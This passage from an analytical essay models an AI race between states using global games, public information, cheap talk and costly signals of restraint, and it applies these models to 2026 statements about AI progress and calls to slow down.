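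When C is between 2.08 and 4.67, private doubts instead lead both states to hold back. If C were common knowledge, they could still end up racing because each expected the other to. Restraint is dominant when C is above 4.67, and racing is dominant when C is below 1.22, whereas the surprise-attack model has no dominance region for restraint. The elimination argument can therefore start from both ends of the range of C, and noise can select restraint as well as racing.

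A modest lead barely changes the cutoff. If one state would win 60 percent of the time when both make the same choice, the cutoff for A = 1 rises from 2.08 to 2.11.

The upper dominance region exists only if the careful state has some chance of winning. If racing alone multiplied a state's odds by ten instead of three, restraint would be best against a racer only if C were above 24.5. If a paused state could never beat a racer, the risk of catastrophe would be 15 percent whether it paused or raced, so the cost of catastrophe would cancel and the upper region would disappear. Private doubts could then lead only to racing, as in the surprise-attack model.

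For other assumptions about equal rivals, let r be the catastrophe risk from a winning racer and q a lone racer's chance of winning. The cutoff is then

C = A(q − ½)(2 − r)/r − 1.

In this model, pausing means building superintelligence carefully, rather than banning it. When both states pause, one of them still wins safely, which is why V is 0.5 when A is 1. Under a lasting ban, neither state would get that prize. If a ban lowered V to 0.3 and left the other payoffs unchanged, mutual restraint would require C to be at least 3, and the cutoff with private doubts would rise to 3.42.

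### Doubts about the payoffs

Several writers doubt that the winner would take everything. A 2026 commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, predicts that Chinese laboratories will follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, just as other countries followed the United States in building the atomic bomb. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes temporary leads from self-reinforcing ones, where, for example, the leader keeps widening the gap by reinvesting its gains. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, questions whether even a selfish racer benefits from going fast.

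If these sceptics are right, A is well below 1 and restraint is easier to sustain. With A at 0.5, the cutoff falls from 2.08 to 0.54. But governments act on what they believe A to be. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin describes a Washington strategy based on the belief that the first to reach AGI gains a permanent advantage. A government that wrongly believes this will race where a better-informed one would hold back.

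States are also not single actors. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American administration has to win elections every few years, which may matter more to it than a danger decades away. Abraham and colleagues describe overlapping races among states, companies and researchers, each with different incentives. A company might race for revenue while its government would prefer restraint, and the decision-maker may have private reasons too. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing could value a quick win very highly. Since C measures the catastrophe against the value of a safe win, that leader's C would be lower. States also have more than two choices, including sabotage. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome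 in a one-shot model.

The danger is the most disputed number. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers, whose median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5 percent. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more. The model uses the risk added by racing, which these surveys don't measure, so 15 percent is a judgement rather than an estimate. The cutoff is very sensitive to this risk. With A at 1, the cutoff is 8.75 if the risk is 5 percent and 0.42 if the risk is 30 percent. Within the range of expert opinion, the same two states could be in a prisoner's dilemma, a trust dilemma, or a game where restraint is best whatever the other does.

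Large disagreements between governments also matter more than small private doubts. Suppose A is 1, the risk is 15 percent, and one government puts C at 4 while its rival puts it at 1. The rival races whatever it expects the first government to do, because for it the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The first government does better by racing too, since it gets −0.175 if it races and −0.2 if it doesn't, even though it thinks a catastrophe would be four times as bad as a safe win would be good.

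## How public news about AI progress can tip the outcome

Governments estimate A and C partly from secret intelligence and partly from public information, such as company announcements, test results and rumours. The states in the earlier global games had only private signals. A public signal also lets each state know what its rival has read, which can matter more than the news itself.

### A shared estimate

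Morris and Shin add public information to the earlier game in which restraint is worth θ, less 1 if the rival races, and racing is worth 0. Both states now start with the same published estimate of θ, called y, whose error has a standard deviation of τ. Each then receives a private signal x, whose error has a standard deviation of σ. A state combines the two sources, giving less weight to the noisier one:

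combined estimate = (σ²y + τ²x) / (σ² + τ²).

It holds back if the combined estimate is above a cutoff κ, which solves

**κ = Φ(√γ(κ − y))**, with **γ = (σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²)**.

The left-hand side is what restraint is worth to a state exactly at the cutoff, which is also the highest chance of a race it can tolerate. The right-hand side is the chance that its rival's combined estimate is lower than its own. If y equals κ, that chance is one half, as in the game without public information. If y is below κ, the state's private signal was better than the published estimate. Part of that difference is probably luck, so the rival has probably received a worse signal. γ measures how strongly the state should draw this inference, and is large when the public estimate is accurate compared with the private signals.

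When γ is at most 2π, or about 6.28, the equation has one solution for every y, and repeated elimination leads both states to it. The example below uses γ = 5, which results from τ = 0.4 and σ of about 0.43.

| Public estimate y | Cutoff κ |
|---|---|
| 0.535 | 0.30 |
| 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 0.487 | 0.60 |
| 0.465 | 0.70 |
| 0.424 | 0.80 |
| 0.327 | 0.90 |

A fall in y from 0.50 to 0.465 raises the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.70, although it lowers each state's combined estimate by less than 0.02. If the rival kept its old cutoff, a state whose combined estimate is exactly 0.50 would see a 53 percent chance of a race, slightly more than it can tolerate, so it would prefer a cutoff of 0.517. The rival reasons the same way. The best reply to 0.517 is 0.534, the best reply to that is 0.549, and so on until the cutoff settles at 0.70.

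If the true value of θ is 0.6, the news cuts the chance that a given state holds back from 59 percent to 19 percent. If both states had kept the old cutoff and just updated their beliefs about θ, the chance would have fallen only to 55 percent. Read in reverse, the table shows that equally small good news can make restraint much more likely.

### The publicity multiplier

To measure this effect, Morris and Shin ask how much better a state's private signal must be to make up for worse public news. They calculate the answer twice, once counting only what the news implies about θ and once also counting what it implies about the rival. The *publicity multiplier* is the second answer divided by the first:

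multiplier = [1 + (τ²/σ²)√γ φ] / [1 − √γ φ].

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at √γ(κ − y), which is never more than 0.399. With γ = 5 and y = 0.50, a fall of 0.01 in y would by itself raise the private signal a state needs by about 0.012. The rival's reaction brings the total increase to about 0.19, so the multiplier is about 16. It drops to 7.5 when y is 0.465 and to about 2 when y is 0.327. Public news therefore has its greatest extra effect on states that were already close to indifferent, while slightly bad news about restraint barely affects a pair for whom restraint was already unattractive.

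A public estimate can decide the outcome even when it adds almost no information. Suppose τ is 0.04 and σ is 0.005. A state then gives the public estimate less than 2 percent of the weight, but γ is still about 4.9. If both states see private signals of 0.52, they hold back when y is 0.50 and race when y is 0.465. In the second case, each thinks there is a 55 percent chance that its rival saw a lower private signal, but it will hold back only if the chance of a race is no more than 52 percent. A published number is therefore enough to produce the uneven rank beliefs that came up in the debate over global games.

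Morris and Shin suggest that the multiplier explains why financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers repeat what everyone knows. A trader who cares what other traders will do learns something from knowing that they have all heard the same announcement. Information also moves markets more when hundreds of participants hear it in a briefing on one conference call than when each participant receives it separately.

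One statistical test, by Michael Chwe, examined what advertisers pay to reach the huge audience of the Super Bowl, the American football final. He sorted products by whether buyers care what other people buy. A computer is more useful if others own the same kind, and people drink beer together, but they don't usually care which batteries their neighbours use. Advertisers paid more per viewer for large audiences when selling products whose buyers care about others' choices, as we would expect if they were paying partly for common knowledge. The test is indirect, and buying beer is very different from making national security decisions, but the result suggests that publicity has a value apart from the information it spreads.

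### When accurate news brings back two equilibria

With σ at 0.43, the states have a single equilibrium only if τ is at least 0.38, so the example above, with τ at 0.40, is close to the limit. If τ falls to 0.30, γ rises to about 17, and the equation has three solutions for any y between 0.40 and 0.60. At y = 0.50, the cutoffs are 0.02, 0.50 and 0.98. The middle one is unstable because a small change in one state's cutoff would lead the other to change its own by more. The states almost always hold back with a cutoff of 0.02 and almost always race with a cutoff of 0.98.

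An accurate public estimate brings the states close to common knowledge. Each can be confident about what the other believes, so any shared expectation about what the other will do can sustain itself. The chain of private doubts no longer selects a single outcome, because a state whose private signal is somewhat better than the public estimate does not assume that its rival's signal is too.

Accurate news can still leave only one equilibrium if it is clear enough. With τ at 0.30, a public estimate of 0.39 does this, and the states race unless their combined estimates exceed about 0.99. But as τ shrinks, the range of y with several equilibria widens until it covers almost all values between 0 and 1.

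Better private signals have the opposite effect. If σ shrinks while τ stays the same, γ approaches zero and the cutoff returns to one half. But private accuracy has to improve much faster than public accuracy to keep a single equilibrium. If τ halves, σ must fall to roughly a quarter of its old value to leave γ unchanged. Morris and Shin extend the result to many players and more general payoffs, and find that a single outcome is also harder to guarantee when others' choices matter more relative to θ. If others' choices matter twice as much, τ must be about 1.4 times as large for their result to guarantee a single outcome. Others' choices matter more in this sense to a state that would lose almost everything by holding back against a racer, so even fairly rough public news might leave both outcomes possible.

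### News that the players create themselves

So far, the public signal y has come from outside the game, but much public information about a technology race comes from the racers themselves. A surge in chip orders, for example, is evidence that somebody thinks racing is worthwhile, and it may also be the start of a race.

George-Marios Angeletos and Iván Werning study this kind of information in *Crises and Prices* (2006). Before players decide whether to attack a currency, they trade an asset whose price depends on the same economic conditions. Their trades reveal some of their private information, which the price pools into a public signal. As private signals become more accurate, the price becomes more accurate even faster, because its error shrinks in proportion to the square of the private error.

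This reverses the effect of better private information. Suppose σ and τ are both 0.5 in the restraint game, which gives γ = 2.7 and one equilibrium. If σ falls to 0.4 and τ stays at 0.5, γ falls to 1.6. But if τ falls in proportion to the square of σ, it drops to 0.32 and γ rises to 11, which allows several equilibria. Angeletos and Werning find similar results when players observe a noisy public signal of one another's actions. If each government's intelligence affects share prices, procurement and construction that the other can observe, small private doubts are a less reliable guide to which outcome will occur.

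The absence of an attack is also public information. In *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (2007), Angeletos, Christian Hellwig and Alessandro Pavan model players who can attack repeatedly and who learn from the fact that a currency peg or a government has survived so far. Its survival shows that conditions were not too bad, and all the players know that the others have seen it survive.

The same reasoning applies to two states that have both held back for a year. If each used a cutoff of 0.5, both now know that the other's signal was above 0.5. A state whose own signal was just above 0.5 can infer that its rival's was higher, so it has less to fear than before. If nothing else changes, neither state has reason to race in the second year.

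But circumstances change, and each state keeps receiving private information. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan show that periods in which no attack is possible can alternate with periods in which one is possible but need not happen, even if underlying conditions stay the same. Those conditions may then determine whether a currency peg eventually falls, but not when or after how many attacks. For a technology race, this partly answers the objection that global games ignore experience. A record of restraint makes further restraint safer, but less so as the information behind it goes out of date, which in AI may take months rather than decades.

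### Whether transparency helps

If people react too strongly to public news, it might be better to publish less of it. Morris and Shin made this argument in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), with a different model. Each of many people chooses a number and wants it to be close both to the true state of the world and to what others choose, with weight r on matching others. Social welfare depends only on how close people's choices are to the truth.

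If α and β are the *precisions* of the public and private signals (one divided by the variance of the error), each person weighs the public signal by α and the private one by β(1 − r). The public signal therefore gets more weight than its accuracy deserves, because it is a better guide to what others will do. The average squared error is

[α + β(1 − r)²] / [α + β(1 − r)]².

With r at 0.75 and β at 1, the errors are:

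| Precision of public signal, relative to private | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| No public signal | 1.00 |
| One eighth | 1.33 |
| One quarter | 1.25 |
| One half | 1.00 |
| Equal | 0.68 |

A rough public signal does harm here because everyone relies on it and makes the same mistake. In the title of his 2006 reply, Lars Svensson called the paper "actually pro-transparency". He pointed out that better public information reduces welfare only if r is above one half and private signals are at least eight times as precise as the public one. He also showed that a public signal at least as precise as the private signals is always better than none. Since central banks usually know at least as much about the economy as individual traders do, he thought the model mostly supported openness.

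Svensson's argument is convincing for central banks but less so for AI. A government with access to its own country's laboratories might know their progress far more precisely than a newspaper interview reveals, so a ratio of eight to one is plausible. It probably knows much less about the rival's laboratories, and public reports may be among its best sources on them.

Both sides of this dispute are hard to apply to rival states for a more basic reason, which is that matching the other's choice does have social value in a trust dilemma. It matters a great deal whether both states hold back or both race, so the effect of transparency depends on what it reveals. Suppose again that σ is 0.43, and that better public reporting lowers τ from 0.58 to 0.40. If the public estimate is 0.6, the cutoff falls from 0.43 to 0.17, which helps restraint. If the estimate is 0.4, the cutoff rises from 0.57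 to 0.83, which helps racing. A body that publishes assessments of AI progress can't know in advance whether they will help restraint or racing.

### Why news of a breakthrough can push either way

In an AI race, the value of restraint depends on several quantities, and one piece of news can change them all. News of a system that greatly speeds up AI research makes winning look more valuable, which raises A, and may also make a loss of control look more disastrous, which raises C.

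In Roussel and colleagues' model, two equal states with small private doubts about C hold back if C is above 3.08A − 1, as calculated in the previous section.

| What the news does | A | C | Cutoff for C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.47 | Both hold back |
| Raises the prize only | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.78 | Both race |
| Raises the prize, and the danger slightly | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.78 | Both race |
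| Raises the prize, and the danger more | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.78 | Both hold back |

In the second row, each state gets about 0.23 from the race, although mutual restraint would still give each 0.55. A state that was certain of its rival's restraint would still hold back, because racing alone would give it only 0.48. Before the news, a state would hold back if it thought the chance of its rival racing was at most 56 percent. The news lowers that limit to 42 percent, so a state that thinks its rival is as likely to race as not will now race. If C were common knowledge, mutual restraint would remain an equilibrium at any C of 1 or more, so the same news would not have forced either state to race.

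The news could also change the states' other estimates. If it also raised the perceived risk of catastrophe from 15 to 17 percent, the cutoff at A = 0.9 would fall to 1.42 and the states would hold back. If it instead convinced them that a lone racer would win 80 rather than 75 percent of the time, because a laboratory that uses AI to build AI pulls away faster, the cutoff would rise to 2.33. That belief alone would cause a race, because the cutoff would be 1.96 even if A stayed at 0.8. The headline "AI is now improving itself" could affect all of these estimates, and the model doesn't determine which will change most.

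A small piece of news can start a race only when C falls within a narrow range. A rise in A from 0.8 to 0.9, for example, changes the outcome only for states whose C lies between 1.47 and 1.78. The range depends on how much racing improves a state's odds, for which Roussel and colleagues themselves use two settings. It runs from 2.13 to 2.53 with the larger improvement and from 0.77 to 0.99 with the smaller one. Two states with C at 1.6 would therefore race both before and after the news with the larger improvement, and hold back both times with the smaller one. Since nobody can measure C to within a few tenths, the theory can explain a sudden change after it happens much better than it can predict one.

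### Two statements from one laboratory

Public statements about whether AI speeds up AI research are probably the closest thing to the public signal y in the present competition. In October 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new Google DeepMind model, reported first that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and second that AI was automating some components of the work, with humans still involved.

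On 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term covers using AI systems to help researchers design, train and debug the next generation.

The two statements could both be true. AI could account for much of a laboratory's progress without speeding up progress overall, if other sources of progress were slowing, and the situation may have changed in the weeks between the statements. But a government that read only the October report would have less reason to raise A than one that read only the November interview.

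The interview was public in the sense the model requires. The Chinese business news service 观点新媒体 covered it the same day in *谷歌DeepMind：递归式自我改进推动模型能力跃升* (2026), including Kavukcuoglu's assurance that Google would not give up human oversight completely. Officials in Washington and Beijing could both read his words, and each could assume that the other had too.

Two governments that read the same news about AI progress cannot assume that they have drawn the same conclusion from it. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop on automated AI research held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that some observers took laboratories' growing use of AI as a sign that fully automated research was coming, while others saw a mundane extension of software tools. News that can be read so differently works partly as a public signal and partly as a private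 one. Each government knows what the other has read but not how the other's estimate has changed, and this weakens the multiplier, the extra influence that news has when each side knows the other has seen it.

Other evidence suggested that progress was accelerating. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of Anthropic in early November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and judged that most of the speed-up was probably due to AI's own contribution. Anthropic and Google may be in different positions. In the model, such disagreement corresponds to a large τ, which lowers γ and makes each new statement less influential. Conflicting public evidence might therefore be less destabilizing than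 a single alarming estimate that everyone believed.

These statements describe the speed of American companies, not what a state would gain by racing. A faster American laboratory suggests to officials in Washington that the United States could take more care and still finish first, but it suggests to officials in Beijing that China's position will be worse next year than it is now. That expected decline gives China a preventive motive, which the model leaves out.

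### The September calls to slow down

The other major public signal of 2026 seemed to point towards restraint. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh write that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools required for pacing.

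If officials believe such warnings, their estimates of C should rise. But the warnings also contained news about A. The Chinese technology site cnBeta covered them on 13 September in *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026). It reported Amodei's view that AI progress had sped up noticeably since the summer, partly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. It also reported an unconfirmed rumour that DeepMind was close to a breakthrough in recursive self-improvement. A reader in Beijing could conclude that AI had become more dangerous, or that the Americans were about to win.

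The article also reported that critics thought the large laboratories might want strict rules because smaller competitors would find them harder to meet. Anthropic had offered to let outside assessors, with access close to that of its own staff, check whether it kept its safety promises. That would be some evidence of sincerity, but Beijing would learn little from it about the American government's intentions.

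Company leaders can reveal what they think about the danger, and perhaps what they would accept if their competitors did too. They can't commit a state to restraint, since a government can fund other developers or start its own programme. All four run American firms, so their statements are at most evidence about one side. Any effect on the race between states would have to appear in government decisions, such as spending on AI or willingness to negotiate limits, and would still be hard to separate from the effects of other events that autumn.

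In the model, a lot could depend on whether both governments believed the warnings. Suppose the September news raises A from 0.8 to 0.9 for both, and C starts at 1.6. If both become more worried, restraint survives as long as C rises above 1.78. If Beijing dismisses the warnings as self-interested and keeps its estimate of C at 1.6, Washington's estimate must rise to about 1.98 for the two tipping points to still add up to more than 1. Beijing would also have to know that Washington had become this worried, which it couldn't learn if Washington kept its alarm private.

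## Talk, provocation and costly signals of restraint

A worried government can tell its rival that it wants restraint, but a government that plans to race would gain by sending the same message. Economists call such statements *cheap talk* because they don't directly affect the sender's payoff, bind nobody and can't be verified. Whether cheap talk can prevent a race depends on what the two sides are unsure about.

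### How a few committed racers make everyone race

In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) study two states that are unsure of each other's motives. Each state has a cost of racing, k, that only it knows. This may include money and political costs, such as a leader's reluctance to take funds from fighting poverty, while the prestige of new weapons would reduce it. The two states' costs are independent, so a state learns nothing about its rival's cost from its own. In the global games of earlier sections, by contrast, both states were estimating the same quantity.

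Mutual restraint is worth 0. Racing alone brings a gain of g, and holding back against a racer brings a loss of d. In the usual notation, V = 0, F = g − k, M = −k and S = −d. A state with k below g races whatever its rival does, and one with k between g and d is in a trust dilemma. If it puts the chance of its rival racing at p, it races when

k < (1 − p)g + pd.

Suppose g is 0.4, d is 10, and a state's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. Each state then has a 5 percent chance of racing whatever its rival does. Given this risk, a state will race if its cost is below 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.88, which raises the chance of racing to 11 percent. That leads states with slightly higher costs to race too, and the chance climbs over the next rounds to 18, 27, 37, 50, 65 and 82 percent, reaching 100 percent in the eighth round.

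Two states race even when each has a cost of 7.5, because neither can see the other's cost. If they could, restraint would pass the risk-dominance test, since V − F (7.1) exceeds M − S (2.5).

Baliga and Sjöström prove that the fear spreads to every type of state if H(k) × d is at least k at every cost k, where H(k) is the chance that a rival's cost is below k. This condition holds when costs vary widely, but can fail when low costs are rare. If H(k) is (k/8)² instead of k/8, the fear can stop spreading while the chance of racing is still below 0.3 percent, although it is still an equilibrium for everyone to race.

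The distrust must also be mutual. In the first example, if one state's cost were public and above 0.88, that state could hold back, and its rival could too unless the rival was one of the 5 percent. So a state would like to prove that its cost is high, but here it can only say so.

### How talk can stop the fear from spreading

Every state wants its rival to hold back, whatever it plans to do itself. If low-cost states admitted to being hawks and the rest said they were doves, the hawks would alarm their rivals and would do better to lie. Baliga and Sjöström show that such a simple division can't prevent a race. They find one that can, with three groups:

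- *Very tough* states, with the lowest costs, say "Dove" and race anyway.
- *Fairly tough* states, with somewhat higher costs, say "Hawk".
- *Normal* states, with the highest costs, say "Dove" and hold back if the rival also says "Dove".

If one state says "Hawk" and the other says "Dove", both race. If both say "Hawk", both hold back, because each has shown that it isn't a state that would race regardless. Fairly tough states say "Hawk", accepting a greater risk of a race so that they know what the rival will do. Very tough states care more about keeping the rival restrained, so they pose as doves.

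This breaks the chain of fear because the states that would have passed it on to states with higher costs have already identified themselves as hawks. In the example, a normal state that hears "Dove" sees a 23 percent chance that its rival is very tough. At that probability, a state races only if its cost is below 2.6, and normal states all have costs above 2.8, so they do not race.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that mutual restraint becomes almost certain as committed racers become extremely rare. Solving their equations for the example, with smaller values of g in the lower rows, shows how rare they have to be:

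| Chance that a state would race regardless | Very tough | Fairly tough | Normal | Chance that both hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 17% | 64% | 44% |
| 1% | 14% | 6% | 80% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2% | 93% | 86% |

Without talk, the chance that both sides hold back is zero in every row. Talk raises that chance greatly, but even with only one committed racer in a hundred, there is still a 35 percent chance that at least one side races.

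Some normal states also get exploited. No form of cheap talk can prevent this, because a state that is certain to race gains by hiding it. Being able to talk doesn't guarantee a good result either. The states may ignore each other's messages, and there is another equilibrium in which both hold back only about half the time, however rare committed racers are. In a prisoner's dilemma, talk doesn't help at all.

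Baliga and Sjöström find historical examples of all three strategies. Britain's offer to Germany of a "naval holiday" for 1913 was a sincere dovish message, Hitler's 1935 naval agreement with Britain was an insincere one, and Ronald Reagan spoke as a hawk before concluding arms control agreements with the Soviet Union. They chose these labels knowing how each case ended, so the cases illustrate the model but don't test it. It also seems doubtful that two governments would read an exchange of threats as reassurance.

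### When both sides doubt the same fact

Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, reach a much gloomier conclusion. In their model, two states know each other's motives but are unsure whether military technology favours attack or defence. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if it favours attack and a trust dilemma otherwise. Each state sees a private signal about which it favours.

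In the trust dilemma from the first section, with V = 10, F = 8, M = 4 and S = 0, a state holds back only if it is at least two thirds sure that its rival will. It must therefore be at least two thirds sure that the rival is at least two thirds sure of the same about it, and so on. In Acharya and Ramsay's simplest case, each further layer of this reasoning raises the signal a state needs by a third of the largest possible error. Since the layers never end, no signal is high enough, and both states race even when each is certain that they are in a trust dilemma. The earlier global game had a cutoff because restraint became more valuable as θ rose, whereas here its value stays the same however strongly technology favours defence.

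Talk fails for a related reason. If a message could persuade a state to hold back, there would be a lowest signal at which it did so. A rival with a slightly lower signal would intend to race but still want the state to hold back, so it would send the same message. Hearing the message therefore wouldn't make the state confident enough to hold back.

Acharya and Ramsay prove this for two kinds of conversation. If only one side can speak, no finite set of messages helps. If both can speak but have only two possible messages each, they prove that talk fails when V − F is less than a seventh of M − S. Such states would race if they saw a one in eight chance that their rival would. The proof doesn't cover the states in the example, which have a tipping point of one third. They leave open whether richer two-way talks could work.

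The two results differ because the states are uncertain about different things. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, states have *private values*, meaning each is unsure how much racing would cost the other. States with different costs make different trade-offs between deceiving the rival and knowing its plans, which gives some of them a reason to say "Hawk". In Acharya and Ramsay's model, states have *common values*, meaning both are unsure of one fact that affects them both. A state with a bad signal then has much the same reason to sound reassuring as a state with a good one, so the rival can't tell which signal a state has from what it says.

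Acharya and Ramsay compare their case to the First World War, when governments misjudged the advantage of attacking, and contrast it with the Second, when the main doubt was about Germany's aims. Both kinds of doubt exist about AI. Talks between the United States and China seem more likely to help if each is mainly unsure how badly the other wants to win. Assurances alone would probably help less if both are mainly unsure how much the first to build superintelligence would gain.

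### Third parties who want a conflict

So far, only the two governments have sent messages. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) adds a "provocateur", someone in country A who wants A to race and its rival B to hold back. Everyone knows what he wants. He knows A's cost of racing, which B does not, and he can send one public message. The model also includes states whose costs are so high that they would hold back whatever happened.

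The provocateur has nothing to gain by alarming B if A will race anyway or will never race. He speaks only when A would hold back if left alone but would race if it expected B to race. B understands this, so it takes the provocation as a sign that A is about to race and usually races too. A expects that reaction and races, as B predicted.

The provocateur's silence also makes B more likely to race than if there were no provocateur. B infers from it that A is not one of the waverers, who would have held back if nobody had provoked B, and the remaining possibilities are worse on average.

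Suppose g is 2, d is 10 and costs are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. The model then gives these results:

| | A races | B races | Both hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| No provocateur | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Provocateur speaks (14% of the time) | 100% | 83% | 0% |
| Provocateur stays silent (86% of the time) | 68% | 62% | 12% |

Both governments would be better off without the provocateur, even if government A is as hawkish as he is. But they can't just agree to ignore him. A proposal to stay calm is itself cheap talk, and a government planning to race would make the same proposal. A leader who doesn't respond may also look weak at home. Baliga and Sjöström's main example is the attack on India's parliament in December 2001 by militants whom they describe as sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence service. India mobilised, and Pakistan moved troops from the Afghan border to face it.

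This result requires strategic complements. If choices are substitutes, as in chicken, frightening B into racing would make A back down, so the provocateur stays silent and has no influence. A pacifist can then influence the outcome. By signalling that A will give way, he makes A more likely to hold back but B more likely to race, so the effect on peace is unclear. When choices are complements, the pacifist has no influence because he would send the calming message whatever he knew, so nobody learns anything from it.

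Some American companies gain from alarm about Chinese AI. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology firms have used the threat of China to seek defence contracts and lighter regulation. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had won a large Pentagon contract, attended President Trump's inauguration and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the AI war.

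The advertisement was public and Wang's interest was obvious, as the model requires. However, the model's provocateur frightens the rival government, whereas such campaigns mainly try to frighten their own government. They fit the model only if Beijing takes them as a sign of what Washington will do. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the 2025 American AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. But this evidence is one person's remark, and it concerns a government plan rather than a company's campaign.

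The companies may also want contracts rather than a race. Transformer accepts that some of those raising the alarm are sincere, and if they have real information about Chinese progress, their warnings inform as well as provoke. In the model, a true provocation would also contain some good news for Beijing, because nobody needs to provoke a government that is certain to race.

### Promises backed by costs

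Acharya and Ramsay suspect that costly signals would often work where talk fails. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines such signals for a leading state, in this case the United States, that may gain overwhelming power from AI. The state wants to prove that it would not use this power to threaten its rivals' survival, which is different from promising not to race.

In their model, the leader first learns whether it is restrained or aggressive, which the rival can't see, and chooses a signal. The rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, the leader gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Suppose war has a payoff of −10 for each side, and exploitation has a payoff of 50 for an aggressive leader, 0 for a restrained one, and −100 for the rival. The rival will attack if it thinks the chance of exploitation is above 10 percent.

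Patell and Guest compare four kinds of signal:

| Signal | When the leader pays | Possible example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Research on AI that respects other states' sovereignty | Fails |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued funding for that research | Fails |
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | A public pledge | Can bind both types |
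| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps the promise | Assets held by a third party | Can bind both types |

The first two fail because an aggressive leader has more to gain from avoiding war. A restrained leader would accept a loss of up to 10 to prevent it. An aggressive leader would accept a loss of up to 60, because avoiding war would save it from losing 10 and let it then gain 50. An aggressive leader will therefore copy any gesture that a restrained one would be willing to make.

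The other two impose a penalty for breaking the promise. If the penalty is at least 50, even an aggressive leader does better by keeping its word. Both types of leader then give the same signal, so the rival never learns which type it faces, but it no longer needs to know because either type will keep the promise.

A signal can separate the two types only if we also assume that an aggressive leader fears leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because the rival might catch up. If the aggressive leader would rather fight now than accept that risk, and the penalty is at least 60, it refuses to make the promise and only a restrained leader makes it. The rival then attacks the leader that refused, so a promise that binds both types keeps the peace better than one that separates them.

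Large enough penalties are hard to find. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries may have little hold over a state that AI has made dominant. Patell and Guest suggest keeping many of the leader's AI chips in a country it doesn't control. The leader could use them remotely but would lose them if it broke its promise. But it might retake the chips by force, or they might be worth little compared with what it stood to gain by breaking the promise.

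A restrained government may also become aggressive later, through an election or because power changes its aims. In the example, if the rival puts the chance of this above 10 percent, it attacks even when the leader has proved that its intentions are good now. Patell and Guest think this could undermine tied hands too. But a penalty that would stop an aggressive leader would also stop one that became aggressive later, unless the gain from exploitation had grown by then. Changing intentions are therefore a greater problem for signals that reveal a leader's character than for penalties that work whatever its character is.

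The rival's uncertainty makes reassurance easier. If the rival sees only a 30 percent chance that AI will give the leader such an advantage, it can tolerate up to a one in three chance that the leader would exploit that advantage. Modest measures, such as giving Congress more control over the use of force, might then be enough to reassure it. But some measures could cause alarm. New limits on secret AI weapons programmes, for example, might lead the rival to think that such weapons are close.

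Credible promises not to exploit a lead could also make a race less likely. They would raise S, the payoff from holding back while the rival races, because coming second would be less dangerous. In the earlier AI model, they would lower the winner's advantage, A, so both states could still hold back even if they feared a catastrophe somewhat less. Since either state might win, both would have to make the promise.

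## Detection delays, hidden capabilities and trust in the rival

A promise to hold back is worth little if neither side can tell whether the other is keeping it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies in this position in *Racing to Ruin*. Each company's only decision is when to stop, because it can never restart, unlike the companies in their later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*.

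### How far rivals go when each sees the other stop

Both companies advance at the same speed until they stop. As in the later paper, each company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, and a disaster would end both companies' profits for good. Unlike in the later paper, the rate of disaster, λ, depends only on how advanced the leader's technology is, not on how far it is ahead of safety knowledge. Once both companies have stopped, the risk of disaster ends and each keeps earning from what it has built.

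Suppose a company's rival has just stopped at the same point in the race. If the company continues, its future profits grow at a proportional rate, but it risks losing all of them at the rate λ. It should stop once λ reaches the growth rate. If continuing raises profits at 50 percent a year, and λ starts at 20 percent a year and grows at 40 percent a year, the company should stop after 2.3 years.

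Fudenberg and Koh prove that neither company goes past this point if each sees immediately when the other stops. A company that stops there knows that its rival will notice, find itself in the position just described, and stop too. If it went on, it would run a growing risk against a rival that might also go on. Unlike the trust dilemma, this game has no equilibrium in which fear keeps the race going, because a company can stop first and let its rival respond.

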